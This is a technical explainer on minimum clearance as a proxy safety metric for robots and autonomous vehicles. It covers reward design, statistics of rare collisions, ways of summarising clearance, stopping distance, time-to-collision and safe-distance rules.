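# Clearance from obstacles as a safety measure, and what happens when an agent's utility function leaves it out

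## Safe behaviour, measured distance and the function an agent optimises

Clearance is the distance from the surface of an agent's body to the nearest surface of an obstacle, an edge or another agent. It is negative if the two overlap. An agent here is anything that chooses its own movements, such as a warehouse robot, a driverless car or a pedestrian. Engineers use clearance to judge how safely machines move. If two robots both cross a room without touching anything, most people would say the one that kept further from the furniture moved more safely. A common measure of this over many runs is the expected minimum clearance, which is the average of the smallest clearance reached in each run.

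Many of these machines choose their movements by optimising a function that gives every course of action a score. Software looks for the course with the highest score. Designers sometimes leave clearance out of the function, and the machine can then pass very close to obstacles and still score well. The vocabulary for this comes mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a high score.

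### What an agent optimises

OpenAI's introductory tutorial *Part 1* defines a *state* as a complete description of the world at one moment and an *observation* as a partial description. A child behind a parked van is part of the state of the street, but she is missing from a robot's observation if the van blocks its camera's view of her.

A *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into probabilities for several actions. *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a *trajectory* as the sequence of states, actions and rewards produced by following a policy from the start of a run to its end. Robot engineers often use the word more narrowly, for positions over time. Measuring clearance requires only the positions and shapes of the agent and whatever is around it.

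One policy produces many different trajectories, since people walk where they like and sensors are noisy. The quantity to maximise is therefore an average:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\tau$ a trajectory that it produces, $r_t$ the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ a discount factor, at most 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Optimising the objective means looking for the policy with the highest $J$. Software rarely finds the best policy, but moves towards higher values of $J$ until the time or the computing budget runs out.

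Some fields minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward. *Learning chordal extensions* (2019), which applies this framework to a graph problem, gives each action a cost and adds up the costs along a trajectory. Minimising the expected total cost is the same as maximising expected reward if each reward is the negative of the corresponding cost. Economists and philosophers speak of utility instead, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, treats maximising expected reward as an instance of the principle of maximum expected utility. The term *stated objective* means the utility, reward or cost function that the agent actually optimises.

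A working example fits in a few lines. *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a robot that learns to cross dense crowds. At each step the robot receives one of the following rewards:

- +10 if it is within 0.3 metres of its goal;
- −20 if its distance to the nearest person is zero or less, which means contact;
- $10\,(d-0.25)$ if that distance $d$, in metres, lies between 0 and 0.25;
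- otherwise, 4 points for every metre of progress towards the goal.

The robot also loses 0.025 points at every step, so delay lowers its total. Leaving discounting aside, the penalty for contact equals the penalty for 800 steps of delay, and the 2-point penalty for one step at 5 centimetres from a person equals that for 80. The formula has no term for startling a dog or blocking a doorway for somebody else, so neither affects how the training ranks two policies that otherwise do equally well.

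### Why collisions alone say so little

Counting collisions, the obvious way to measure safety, reveals little about a reasonably good agent, because such an agent has very few collisions and a count of zero is weak evidence of safety.

Suppose a robot completes 300 independent runs and hits nothing. If the chance of a collision in any one run is $p$, the chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Now find the value of $p$ at which a clean record becomes a 5% fluke:

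$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 runs without a collision, it gives an upper 95% confidence limit of 3/300, so the robot could still hit something as often as once in every hundred runs. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explained the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero. They credited it to the statistician Hanley and recommended it for samples above 30.

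A record of 300 clean runs also can't distinguish a good robot from a mediocre one. A robot that collides once in 300 runs on average has a 37% chance of completing 300 runs without a collision. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If they all use the same corridor, furniture and software, they are closer to one run repeated 300 times, and the true collision rate elsewhere could be much higher than 1 in 100.

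In 2016 Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, that driverless cars would have to be driven hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability on deaths and injuries. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports the best-known figure from that work, which is that it would take 275 million miles without a failure to show a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at 95% confidence. The rule of three gives the same figure, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million.

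Crashes of any kind are more common than deaths, but still too rare for short tests to be informative. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Michigan records to estimate the human crash rate at 3 per million miles. An autonomous car would therefore need to drive about a million miles without a crash before we could conclude that it crashes no more often than human drivers. They also tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulated traffic that deliberately produced dangerous situations, then corrected the statistics for the extra danger. They estimated that it would crash 3.01 times per thousand miles, about a thousand times the human rate. Even at that rate, a car would finish a 100-mile test drive without a crash about three times in four.

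Companies nonetheless cite clean records. In March 2026 a delivery robot from Coco Robotics broke the glass of a Chicago bus shelter. CBS News' *Second delivery robot crashes into bus shelter, this time in Old Town* reports that the company called it the first collision "with a structure like this" in more than one million miles of deliveries. By the rule of three, a million miles without such a collision would have been compatible with a rate of up to three per million miles. A robot from Serve Robotics had hit another shelter the day before, and that company pointed to hundreds of thousands of deliveries without a serious incident. In CBS News' *Delivery robot goes viral after crashing into West Town bus shelter*, the organiser of a petition against the robots cited hundreds of incidents that residents had sent him. The two sides were probably counting different things, since the companies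 limited their claims to "serious" incidents and collisions with "a structure like this".

Road authorities also face a delay, because they can't learn from a crash until it has happened and somebody has reported and mapped it. Salah, Li and Wang (2026), in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, note that misjudged gaps and aggressive right turns can persist at an intersection for years before they cause enough crashes to appear in the statistics. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026) reports that collecting enough crash data for a reliable evaluation can take years on local roads, and that recording standards vary between organisations and regions.

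### Clearance to an obstacle, an edge and another agent

A *proxy safety measure* is a quantity that researchers measure in place of harm because harm is rare or costly to observe. Traffic researchers call it a "surrogate safety measure". Clearance is one of the simplest. Every run provides data on it, because a robot crossing a room has a clearance at every instant, whether or not it hits anything.

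The service robot in *TASC* (2026) measures the distance from its centre to the nearest wall, and a run ends as a wall collision once that distance falls to 0.55 metres. The robot's radius is 0.35 metres, so it is still 0.2 metres from the wall at that moment. This matters when comparing published figures, because a distance measured from the centre overstates clearance by the robot's radius, and a "collision" in a results table may not involve any contact.

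Unlike a wall, an edge does not stop an agent from crossing it. A car 1.85 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has about 82 centimetres of clearance to the line on either side. If it drifts 90 centimetres to the left, the clearance on that side is about −8 centimetres, so part of the car is in the next lane. If that lane is empty, the drift does not show up in a collision count. This is one reason why safety researchers have used unintentional lane deviations, alongside near-crashes, to study distracted, tired and teenage drivers, as *From Lagging to Leading* recounts. Clearance to the edge of a loading dock can also be negative, with worse consequences.

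With another agent, both parties can change the distance. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, compute the clearance between a car and a pedestrian at time $t$ as

$$c_t = \lVert X_t - P_t\rVert - r_e - r_p$$

where $X_t$ is the planned position of the car, $P_t$ the position of the pedestrian, $r_e = 1.0$ metre the car's half-width and $r_p = 0.4$ metres the radius of a standing adult. If the two positions are 2.4 metres apart, the clearance is 1 metre, which they take as the outer edge of personal space. The formula treats the car as a circle and ignores its length. That is fair for a pedestrian whom the car passes side-on and too generous for one who stands in front of the bumper.

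Measuring clearance can reveal events that a collision count misses. In late August 2026 a two-year-old fell on a San Francisco crosswalk, and her father said that a Waymo robotaxi stopped within 13 feet (about 4 metres) of her. Waymo said that the car would not have hit her, according to Maxwell (2026), in *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell*. A collision count would record this as zero, the same as a trip without incident. The distance gives the two sides a measurement to argue over, but it cannot settle the argument by itself, because a 4-metre gap is more dangerous when the car is moving at 30 miles an hour than at walking pace.

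### Two meanings of "proxy"

Writers on this subject use "proxy" for two different relations, and the confusion does damage.

In safety measurement, a proxy is something measured in place of harm. *From Lagging to Leading* quotes the phrase "proxy measures of driving behaviors correlated to safety outcomes" from an earlier framework for automated driving. Clearance is such a proxy, and it fails if larger distances are not correlated with lower danger. A car that barely moves keeps well clear of everyone. Yang and colleagues point out that a driving policy that never gets near a pedestrian because it plans short trips can score as well as one that detects the pedestrian and yields.

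In AI alignment, which tries to make systems behave as people intend, a proxy is the stated objective. It stands in for the *intended utility*, meaning what the designers and the people affected want, whether or not anyone has written it down. The two can differ widely, as the terminal rewards of *TASC* show. The robot gets +50 for reaching its goal and −50 for hitting a pedestrian, hitting a wall or running out of time, yet hardly anybody believes that being late is as bad as hitting a pedestrian. The paper discusses how this choice can reduce safety, and other terms in the reward penalise proximity, but the terminal rewards still show that a formula used to train a robot need not express anyone's considered values.

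In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an older OpenAI paper, Ray, Achiam and Amodei describe the general worry that a reward function can look correct but be wrong and produce unsafe behaviour. They note that a hand-written specification can go wrong by leaving out a penalty for something unsafe. A feature that matters to the intended utility but is missing from the stated objective is an *omitted attribute*.

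Clearance is a proxy safety measure when an engineer computes it after a run and part of the stated objective when an engineer writes it into the reward, and it can be both. Problems arise when a team would judge the robot by its clearance but trains it on a reward in which clearance is an omitted attribute. Ray and colleagues deliberately include this arrangement in their experiments. Their simulated robots earn reward for tasks such as reaching a goal or pushing a box, while a separate cost function records unsafe events such as touching a fragile object. Some of the learning algorithms use a reward that contains no information about those costs. The costs are mostly yes-or-no events rather than distances, but the structure is the same.

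### The delivery robot

Suppose a delivery robot's objective adds points for arriving, subtracts a little for every second on the way and subtracts a lot for contact. A child is standing beside its route on the pavement, and the robot can pass her at one metre or at five centimetres. The robot's model gives her no chance of stepping sideways, so the two passes earn the same score if they take equally long, and the closer one scores higher if it saves half a second. The child's parents and the people who built the robot would choose the metre, but the objective has no term for that preference. This is a *collision-only objective*, meaning one that penalises contact and gives the same score at every distance short of contact.

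The assumption about the child's movements matters because, if the robot's model allowed for a sudden step to the left, passing at five centimetres would carry some probability of contact and so incur an expected penalty. An agent penalised only for collisions can therefore still keep some distance, based on the collisions it predicts. It will not keep any extra distance to avoid frightening the child or to allow for things its predictions miss.

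The H2INT reward becomes a collision-only objective if one deletes its third line and rewards progress at the distances that line covers. Under that objective, two contact-free runs of 60 steps with the same start and the same final approach to the goal each lose 1.5 points to the time penalty, collect the same total for progress before discounting, and get 10 points for arriving. With the third line restored, a robot that spends three of those steps 5 centimetres from the child loses 6 points and gets no progress reward for those steps.

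*Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025), a survey of methods based on deep reinforcement learning, finds a penalty for uncomfortable closeness in every work it covers. The survey treats such a penalty as part of what makes navigation socially aware, so work without one was unlikely to be included. The finding therefore doesn't show what robots on actual pavements optimise. A reward that includes the penalty may also fail to favour a wider clearance. The full H2INT reward has no distance penalty beyond 25 centimetres, so a pass at 26 centimetres scores as well as a pass at one metre.

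## From single distances to an expected minimum

A single run of a robot can contain thousands of distances, and a test contains many runs. The expected minimum clearance reduces them all to one number:

$$\bar m=\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{t}\,\min_{j}\;c(A_t,O_{j,t})\right]$$

Here $A_t$ and $O_{j,t}$ are the spaces that the agent's body and object $j$ fill at time $t$, and $c$ is the clearance between them. To evaluate the formula from the inside out, one chooses shapes for the bodies, measures the agent's clearance from each object, takes the smallest clearance at each moment, then the smallest in each run, and averages these minimums over the runs.

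robometric_frame, a Python library for evaluating robot policies, does the last two steps in a few lines of code. It leaves the earlier ones to a distance function that the user writes. Two teams can therefore use the same library, report the same metric and have measured quite different things.

### Shapes and signed distance

The simplest shape for representing a vehicle is a point. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025) use points in *Edge-Based Multimodal Sensor Data Fusion with Vision Language Models (VLMs)*, where they test REACT, a planner that adjusts a car's planned path when roadside equipment warns of a crash ahead. They define minimum clearance as the smallest distance, over all steps of the plan, between the car's predicted position and that of any other vehicle. To make up for leaving out the vehicles' outlines, they count any distance under 5 metres as a collision.

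But nine of the ten minimum clearances they report for different combinations of weather and time of day are under 5 metres. The minimum in rain at night is 1.09 metres, and two cars 1.85 metres wide overlap if their centres are that close. They interpret this value as a sign that REACT is more cautious in poor visibility, which is hard to reconcile with the geometry. Short distances are expected, since the test frames come from the moments around simulated crashes and near misses. But without outlines, we can't tell from these distances whether a car narrowly missed something or hit it.

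Giving each body a radius costs almost nothing. The disc that Yang and colleagues use in *Beyond the Leaderboard* stands in for a car 4.08 metres long and 1.85 metres wide. The table compares it with two other shapes, again for a pedestrian of radius 0.4 metres whose centre is 2.4 metres from the car's:

| Shape of the car | Clearance if she is beside the car | Clearance if she is in front of it |
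|---|---|---|
| Disc of radius 1.0 m | 1.00 m | 1.00 m |
| Smallest circle around the whole car, radius 2.24 m | −0.24 m | −0.24 m |
| Rectangle, 4.08 × 1.85 m | 1.08 m | −0.04 m |

The small disc measures a metre of clearance for a pedestrian the bumper has already hit. The large circle never misses a contact, but it shows an overlap with someone standing more than a metre from the door. *Differentiable Environment-Trajectory Co-Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Navigation* (Gao, Fadini and colleagues, 2026) optimises the layout of warehouses and road junctions, and allows enclosing circles for irregular obstacles because the error is on the safe side.

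Gao and colleagues model their robots as circles with a radius of 0.3 metres, but their collision constraint only requires the centres of two robots to be 0.3 metres apart. At that distance, the robots would overlap by 0.3 metres. Both this constraint and the one for shelves would be correct if 0.3 metres were the diameter, so they may have written "radius" by mistake.

Once the bodies have shapes, the clearance between them is

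$$c(A,O)=\begin{cases}\displaystyle\min_{a\in A,\;o\in O}\lVert a-o\rVert & \text{if } A \text{ and } O \text{ are apart}\\[2ex] -\min\{\lVert v\rVert : A+v \text{ and } O \text{ do not overlap}\} & \text{if they overlap}\end{cases}$$

The second line is the negative of the length of the shortest shift $v$ that would separate the two bodies. For two discs, both lines equal the distance between the centres minus the sum of the radii.

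Several published definitions drop the sign of the distance or keep it only in some cases. According to its documentation, robometric_frame raises an error if a distance is negative, so a user whose robot overlaps an obstacle has to set the distance to zero or measure something else. One example in the documentation has two walls and takes the absolute distance to the nearer one, so a robot that has gone a metre through the wall scores the same as a robot a metre in front of it. Gao and colleagues do use negative values, but they take the shortest distance between the two boundaries. If a robot is only partly inside a shelf, the boundaries cross and that distance is zero, however deep the robot is.

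### The nearest object at each moment

The next step keeps only the closest object:

$$c_t=\min_j\,c(A_t,O_{j,t})$$

The line $ax+by+q=0$ represents an edge, scaled so that $a^2+b^2=1$ and $ax+by+q$ is positive on the safe side. A disc of radius $r$ centred at $(x,y)$ has a clearance of $ax+by+q-r$, which is negative when any part of the disc is over the edge.

For a car the angle matters too. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-CASE*, derive the clearances to the left and right edges of a lane:

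$$c_L=\tfrac12 w+e_y-h,\qquad c_R=\tfrac12 w-e_y-h,\qquad h=\tfrac12\left(L_v\,|\sin e_\psi|+w_v\,|\cos e_\psi|\right)$$

Here $w$ is the width of the lane, $L_v$ and $w_v$ are the length and width of the car, $e_y$ is how far the car is to the right of the lane's centre, and $e_\psi$ is the angle between the car and the lane. When a car turns relative to its lane, its corners swing outwards and $h$ grows.

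Their controller uses these formulas to decide which movements are safe. They calculate the clearances in their results with a simpler formula, $\tfrac12(w-w_v)-|e_y|$, which ignores the car's angle to the lane. For a car of 4.08 by 1.85 metres in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, the simple formula gives about 82 centimetres at any angle, while the full one gives 65 centimetres at 5 degrees and 48 at 10. The difference is largest in a skid, when the car points furthest from its lane and an accurate clearance would be most useful.

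The distance between two moving agents must be measured from their positions at the same instant. Suppose two robots, each moving at 1 metre per second, follow paths that cross at right angles, and the second reaches the crossing point four seconds after the first. The distance between the paths is zero, but the robots' centres never come closer than 2.83 metres. Gao and colleagues compare agents at the same time step for this reason.

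The result also depends on which objects are on the list. *Beyond the Leaderboard* measures clearance to one chosen pedestrian, the REACT paper to other vehicles, and *VLM-CASE* to the edges of the lane, so their figures aren't comparable. Putting every object on one list can hide a close approach to a person. If a robot follows a corridor wall at 30 centimetres, its minimum clearance is at most 30 centimetres, and passing 40 centimetres from a person doesn't change it. Keeping separate minima for walls, edges and people avoids this.

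### One number for each run

The run now has one clearance for each moment, and there are several ways to summarise the series. Suppose two robots each drive for 100 seconds and keep 2 metres from everything, except while they are 10 centimetres from a person. The first robot stays that close for 2 seconds and the second for 20 seconds.

| Summary | Formula | 2 seconds close | 20 seconds close |
|---|---|---|---|
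| Minimum | $\min_t c_t$ | 0.1 m | 0.1 m |
| Mean | $\frac1T\sum_t c_t$ | 1.96 m | 1.62 m |
| 5th percentile | largest $q$ with $c_t<q$ for at most 5% of the run | 2.0 m | 0.1 m |
| Exposure below 0.5 m | $\frac1T\sum_t \mathbf 1[c_t<0.5]$ | 2% | 20% |

The minimum gives both robots the same score, because it ignores how long the approach lasted. The mean hides the approach behind all the uneventful driving. The 5th percentile discards anything that takes up less than a twentieth of the run, which could include a fatal collision. Exposure counts 49 centimetres and an overlap as the same thing. (*Beyond the Leaderboard* uses the word "exposure" for something else, the distance a policy plans to drive relative to a human driver.)

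In one group of *VLM-CASE* experiments, a mean over time made the worse controller look better. A simulated car drove along a winding, snowy route with no other traffic. One controller, Fixed-Envelope, assumed dry-road grip throughout. The full VLM-CASE controller used a vision-language model, an AI model that interprets images and text, to recognise snow in the camera picture and lowered the assumed grip accordingly. Fixed-Envelope left the lane in 12 of its 18 runs and the full controller in none. Yet the average distance from the lane centre was about 5 centimetres for Fixed-Envelope and 20 for the full controller. Yang and colleagues explain that a run ended when the car left its lane, so the failing controller's average came mostly from the easy driving before that point. The average of the minimum clearances ranked the two correctly, at −0.14 metres for Fixed-Envelope and +0.18 metres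 for the full controller.

The minimum also depends on the length of a run, since it can only fall as the run goes on. Suppose a delivery route consists of $n$ similar stretches, and the smallest clearance on each is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1 metre, independently of the others. The expected minimum over the whole route is $1/(n+1)$ metres, which is 50 centimetres for one stretch and about 9 for ten. A company that recorded each of the ten stretches as a separate run could therefore raise its published figure from about 9 centimetres to 50 without changing the robot.

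*Beyond the Leaderboard* avoids relying on a single summary. For each plan of 2.5 seconds, Yang and colleagues compute four:

- $S$, the mean clearance over time, with every value above 10 metres counted as 10;
- $A$, which is 1 if the minimum clearance is above zero and 0 otherwise;
- $C$, the minimum clearance in metres, with negative values set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1;
- $T$, the time until the clearance first drops below 1 metre, as a fraction of 2.5 seconds, or 1 if it never does.

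If the clearance shrinks steadily from 3 metres to half a metre over the plan, then $S$ is 1.75 metres, $A$ is 1, $C$ is 0.5 and $T$ is 0.8. The cap in $S$ stops scenes with a distant pedestrian from dominating the average. $C$ treats every clearance above a metre as equally good and every overlap as equally bad, so it doesn't measure how hard a car would hit somebody.

Gao and colleagues choose a mean that gives more weight to short distances. After scaling, each moment contributes a risk of

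$$u_t=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\epsilon}{c_t+\epsilon} & \text{if } c_t\le\tau\\[1.5ex] 0 & \text{if } c_t>\tau\end{cases}$$

where $\tau$ is a distance they regard as safe and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. They average the risk over time, objects and agents, and subtract it from 1 to get a safety score. With $\epsilon$ at 10 centimetres and $\tau$ at 2.5 metres, contact contributes 1, a clearance of 10 centimetres contributes 0.5 and one of 90 centimetres contributes 0.1. One moment of contact therefore lowers the score exactly as much as ten moments at 90 centimetres.

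Their own results suggest that averaging can hide collisions. In a warehouse with the standard shelf layout, the safety score rose from 0.878 with four robots to 0.909 with eight, but collisions also rose, from none to 0.063 per robot. With randomly placed shelves, the score rose from 0.870 to 0.913 while collisions went from none to 0.144 per robot. This is probably because the score averages each robot's risk over all the other robots and shelves, and most of the additional robots are too far away to add any risk.

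### One number for many runs

Let $m_i$ be the minimum clearance in run $i$. Over $n$ runs, one estimates the expected minimum clearance by $\frac1n\sum_i m_i$. It is easy to take the minimum and the average in the wrong order. Take two runs with two moments each, and clearances of (0.1, 1.9) and (1.9, 0.1) metres. Each run has a minimum of 0.1, so the expected minimum is 0.1 metres. If somebody first averages the runs moment by moment, the averages are (1.0, 1.0), and their minimum is 1.0 metre. Both robots passed within 10 centimetres of something, but at different times, and the averaging erased it. The error always goes in the same direction:

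$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_t c_t\right]\;\le\;\min_t\,\mathbb{E}\left[c_t\right]$$

A plot of average clearance against time is therefore a poor way to find near misses. Its lowest point is never below the expected minimum clearance and can be far above it.

Averaging the minimum clearance from each run can still hide collisions. Suppose policy A has a minimum clearance of 0.5 metres in every run, while policy B has 0.6 metres in 90% of runs and overlaps an obstacle by 0.4 metres in the other 10%. If overlap counts as negative clearance, both policies average 0.5 metres, even though only B collides with anything.

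| Summary over runs | Formula | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected minimum clearance | $\frac1n\sum_i m_i$ | 0.5 m | 0.5 m |
| Worst run | $\min_i m_i$ | 0.5 m | −0.4 m |
| Share of runs below 0 | $\frac1n\sum_i \mathbf 1[m_i<0]$ | 0% | 10% |
| Average of the worst 5% | mean of the lowest $0.05n$ values of $m_i$ | 0.5 m | −0.4 m |

Policy B collides in one run in ten, yet it has the same expected minimum clearance as a policy that never collides, because ten extra centimetres in each of the other nine runs offset the collision. If a user sets overlaps to zero to satisfy robometric_frame, Policy B scores higher than the collision-free policy, at 0.54 metres. In a test of only ten runs, Policy B has a 35% chance of no collision, in which case its estimate is 0.6 metres.

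The other summaries have weaknesses too. The worst run depends on the number of runs, so the same robot will usually look worse after 3,000 runs than after 30. The share of runs below a threshold depends on the threshold. Raising it from 0 to 0.55 metres makes all of Policy A's runs count as failures but only 10% of Policy B's, which reverses the ranking. The average of the worst few per cent, which finance calls expected shortfall, ranks A above B at every fraction below 100%. But it uses little of the data, since the worst 5% of 40 runs is only two runs.

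The *VLM-CASE* tests produced something close to Policy B. In the hardest group, a car ahead braked to a stop on a snowy road at night. Fixed-Envelope failed in 9 of 18 runs, mostly by sliding out of its lane, but its minimum clearance to the lane edge still averaged +0.08 metres. If the successful runs kept about 0.7 metres, as the full controller did on the same road, the failed ones must have averaged about half a metre over the line. The basic controller, which had no such safety limits, succeeded only once in 18 runs, yet its average was higher, at 0.16 metres. In some of its failures it stopped too close behind the other car, which clearance to the lane edge does not measure.

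Yang and colleagues also report standard deviations, which reveal the problem. Fixed-Envelope has a standard deviation of 0.68 metres, more than eight times its average, while the full controller's is 0.07 metres. If the paper had reported only the expected minimum, readers would have seen a small positive number and no sign of the nine failures.

### Errors in the measurements

Software measures clearance at separate moments, and the true minimum usually falls between two of them. Without sensor noise, the sampled minimum can be too large but never too small. If the clearance changes by at most $v$ metres per second and the samples are $\Delta t$ seconds apart, the error is at most $v\,\Delta t/2$. *Beyond the Leaderboard* samples plans every 0.1 seconds. At 8 metres per second, one of the speeds it tests, the error is at most 0.4 metres.

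The error is usually much smaller than that when a car passes somebody side-on, because the distance changes slowly near its minimum. With the radii in that paper, if a car passes a standing pedestrian in a straight line with half a metre to spare, the measured clearance is at most 4 centimetres too high. But sampling could miss a graze if the overlap is less than about 6 centimetres.

Coarser paths can produce large errors in clearance. One example in the robometric_frame documentation has two successive trajectory points 5 metres apart. A pillar halfway between them would count as 2.5 metres away, although the straight line between the points goes through it. Measuring the distance to the line segments that join the points removes this error.

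Sensor noise has the opposite effect. Suppose a robot drives alongside a wall at exactly 50 centimetres, and each reading has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. The readings are right on average, but their minimum is usually too low. The expected minimum is about 37 centimetres over 100 readings and about 34 over 1,000. A sensor that takes readings more often therefore makes the same drive look more dangerous. A low percentile is steadier, but it ignores brief approaches. Neither summary helps if the sensor misses an object, because an undetected object has no recorded distance. A robot evaluated on its own sensor data can therefore appear to have kept a safe distance even if it passed close to a child it failed to detect.

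The minimum clearance also depends on whether the paths used to calculate it are predicted, planned or recorded. In the REACT paper, Yang and colleagues use predicted positions for the car and the vehicles around it. If the model wrongly predicts that a neighbouring car will pull away, the minimum clearance goes up. *Beyond the Leaderboard* compares the car's planned path with the pedestrian's recorded path. This avoids errors in predicting where the pedestrian will go, but the car never drives the planned path, so the recording can't show how the pedestrian would react to it.

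The *VLM-CASE* figures come from paths the car actually drove in a simulator. Its controllers make a new plan 20 times a second and carry out only the first action of each, so a clearance near the end of a plan describes a movement the car may never make. Fixed-Envelope's plans had to stay within the lane edges at every predicted step, but they were computed with a friction coefficient of 0.8 on snow when the real value was 0.2. With a quarter of the grip, a car can take a bend at only half the speed. A clearance computed from those plans would have shown the car inside its lane in many of the runs in which it slid off the road.

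## What distance does and does not say about danger

Whether a robot half a metre from a person can stop in time depends on its speed and direction, how soon it reacts and how hard it can brake. Clearance measures none of these, and it doesn't account for what the person will do next or how badly a collision would hurt her.

### Stopping distance

Suppose a robot is heading straight for somebody who is standing still. During its reaction time $t_r$ it continues at speed $v$ and covers a distance of $v\,t_r$. Then it brakes at a constant rate $b$. It takes $v/b$ seconds to stop, at an average speed of $v/2$, and so covers another $v^2/2b$. The total is the stopping distance:

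$$d_{\text{stop}}=v\,t_r+\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

The same clearance can be enough at one speed and too little at another. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², a robot moving at 1 m/s needs 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45 metres to stop, and one moving at 2 m/s needs 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 metres. If each robot detects a person 0.5 metres ahead, the slower one stops with 5 centimetres to spare. The faster one travels 40 centimetres before its brakes act, has 10 centimetres left, and hits the person at about 1.9 m/s.

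Doubling the speed quadruples the braking part of the stopping distance. So does losing three quarters of the grip, as on the snowy roads in the *VLM-CASE* tests. Direction also matters, because the stopping-distance formula applies only to obstacles ahead. A robot can drive along a wall at 2 m/s with 10 centimetres of clearance without touching it, but 10 centimetres in front of the bumper is far too little at that speed.

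Clearance is also a poor guide to how severe a collision would be. A robot that hits somebody at 1.9 m/s has about 14 times the kinetic energy it would have at 0.5 m/s. Liu and colleagues sort their simulated crashes into four classes by the difference in speed at impact, from under 5 miles per hour to over 15, but the clearance at impact is zero in all four.

### Time-to-collision and required braking

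Time-to-collision is the time until contact if both parties keep their present speed and direction. For one vehicle following another, Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues (2025), in *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles*, give the conventional formula, which in terms of the gap $g$ is

$$\text{TTC}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{g}{v-v_0} & \text{if } v>v_0\\[1.5ex] \infty & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

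where $v$ is the speed of the vehicle behind and $v_0$ that of the vehicle in front. The two robots above have times-to-collision of 0.5 and 0.25 seconds, so the measure separates two cases that clearance treats as equal.

Time-to-collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, fails as a measure of danger when the gap is not closing. Suppose two robots drive side by side down a corridor at 1 m/s, 5 centimetres apart. Their closing speed is zero, so the division is undefined, and by convention the time-to-collision is infinite. But if one of them veers 3 degrees towards the other, they touch in about a second.

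When two cars pass in opposite directions, software that considers only distance along the road calculates a time-to-collision that falls almost to zero as they draw level, however much room there is between them. Liu and colleagues tested the driving system Autoware.Universe against an oncoming car that drifted out of its lane. In 20 runs, the cars passed without touching, yet the time-to-collision fell to between 0.002 and 0.09 seconds. If the software also considered sideways positions, two cars on parallel paths would have an infinite time-to-collision throughout, even if their mirrors almost touched.

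Two-dimensional versions of time to collision calculate when the gap along the road will close, then check whether the vehicles will overlap sideways at that moment. They also calculate when the sideways gap will close, check for overlap along the road, and take the shorter time. Behera and colleagues extended this to lorries by treating the tractor and trailer as separate bodies that can point in different directions. In simulations of a lorry cutting in front of a car, their measure identified 14 of 15 sideswipe collisions, while an existing two-dimensional formula identified 7. The other 15 scenarios were apparently rear-end collisions, so the test provides little evidence about false alarms.

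Time-to-collision still doesn't account for the brakes. Required deceleration, which is how hard a vehicle would have to brake to avoid contact, can be compared with what its brakes can deliver. For a stationary obstacle it is $v^2/2g$, where $v$ is the vehicle's speed and $g$ is the remaining gap. After the reaction time, the slower of the two robots has 30 centimetres left and needs 1.7 m/s², which its brakes can deliver. The faster one has 10 centimetres left and needs 20 m/s², ten times what its brakes can deliver.

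Liu and colleagues use required deceleration to grade the difficulty of their tests. They base the boundaries between grades on recordings of human drivers and the grip of a dry road. For a pedestrian stepping into the road, a test is medium-risk if the car must brake at 1.96 to 3.78 m/s², and infeasible above 7.06 m/s². A stationary pedestrian 6 metres ahead would therefore be a medium-risk case for a car at 5 m/s, but a car at 10 m/s could not stop in time.

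When two paths cross, researchers often measure *post-encroachment time*, the time between one party leaving the shared area and the other entering it. If a car drives over a spot on a crossing 0.8 seconds after a pedestrian leaves it, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 seconds. Liu and colleagues class anything under 1 second as aggressive and 1.5 to 2 seconds as normal. The measure uses only what happened, so it requires no assumption about what either party would have done, but a car's software can't use it to decide whether to brake.

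### Minimum safe distances

Instead of measuring danger after the fact, engineers can set a minimum distance that depends on speed and braking. Nistér, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field*, describe such a rule for the chipmaker NVIDIA. If two cars drive towards each other, both must start braking by the moment the distance between them equals the sum of their stopping distances. If one car follows another, the car behind must be able to stop even if the car in front brakes as hard as it physically can. With reaction time included, this gives a minimum gap of

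$$d_{\min}=v_r t_r+\frac{v_r^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

where $r$ stands for the rear car and $f$ for the front one. Take two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h), a reaction time of 1 second, and braking of 6 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front one. The minimum gap is 38 metres. A driver 10 metres behind is therefore 28 metres too close, although the time-to-collision is infinite because both cars are moving at the same speed.

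NVIDIA's general version represents each road user by the region of space and time it could pass through while braking. Everyone must brake, or do something at least as good, before two of these regions overlap. Nistér and colleagues argue that no collisions can occur if everyone complies. They also say that no rule can guarantee safety regardless of what others do, since a car with vehicles on all sides has nowhere to go if the one in front brakes and the one behind accelerates.

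The assumptions are harder to choose for pedestrians. The framework allows for a person who might run in any direction. A car at 5 m/s that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about a second to stop, and in that time a person running at 3 m/s covers about 3 metres. On that assumption, the car would have to slow down for almost everyone on a narrow pavement.
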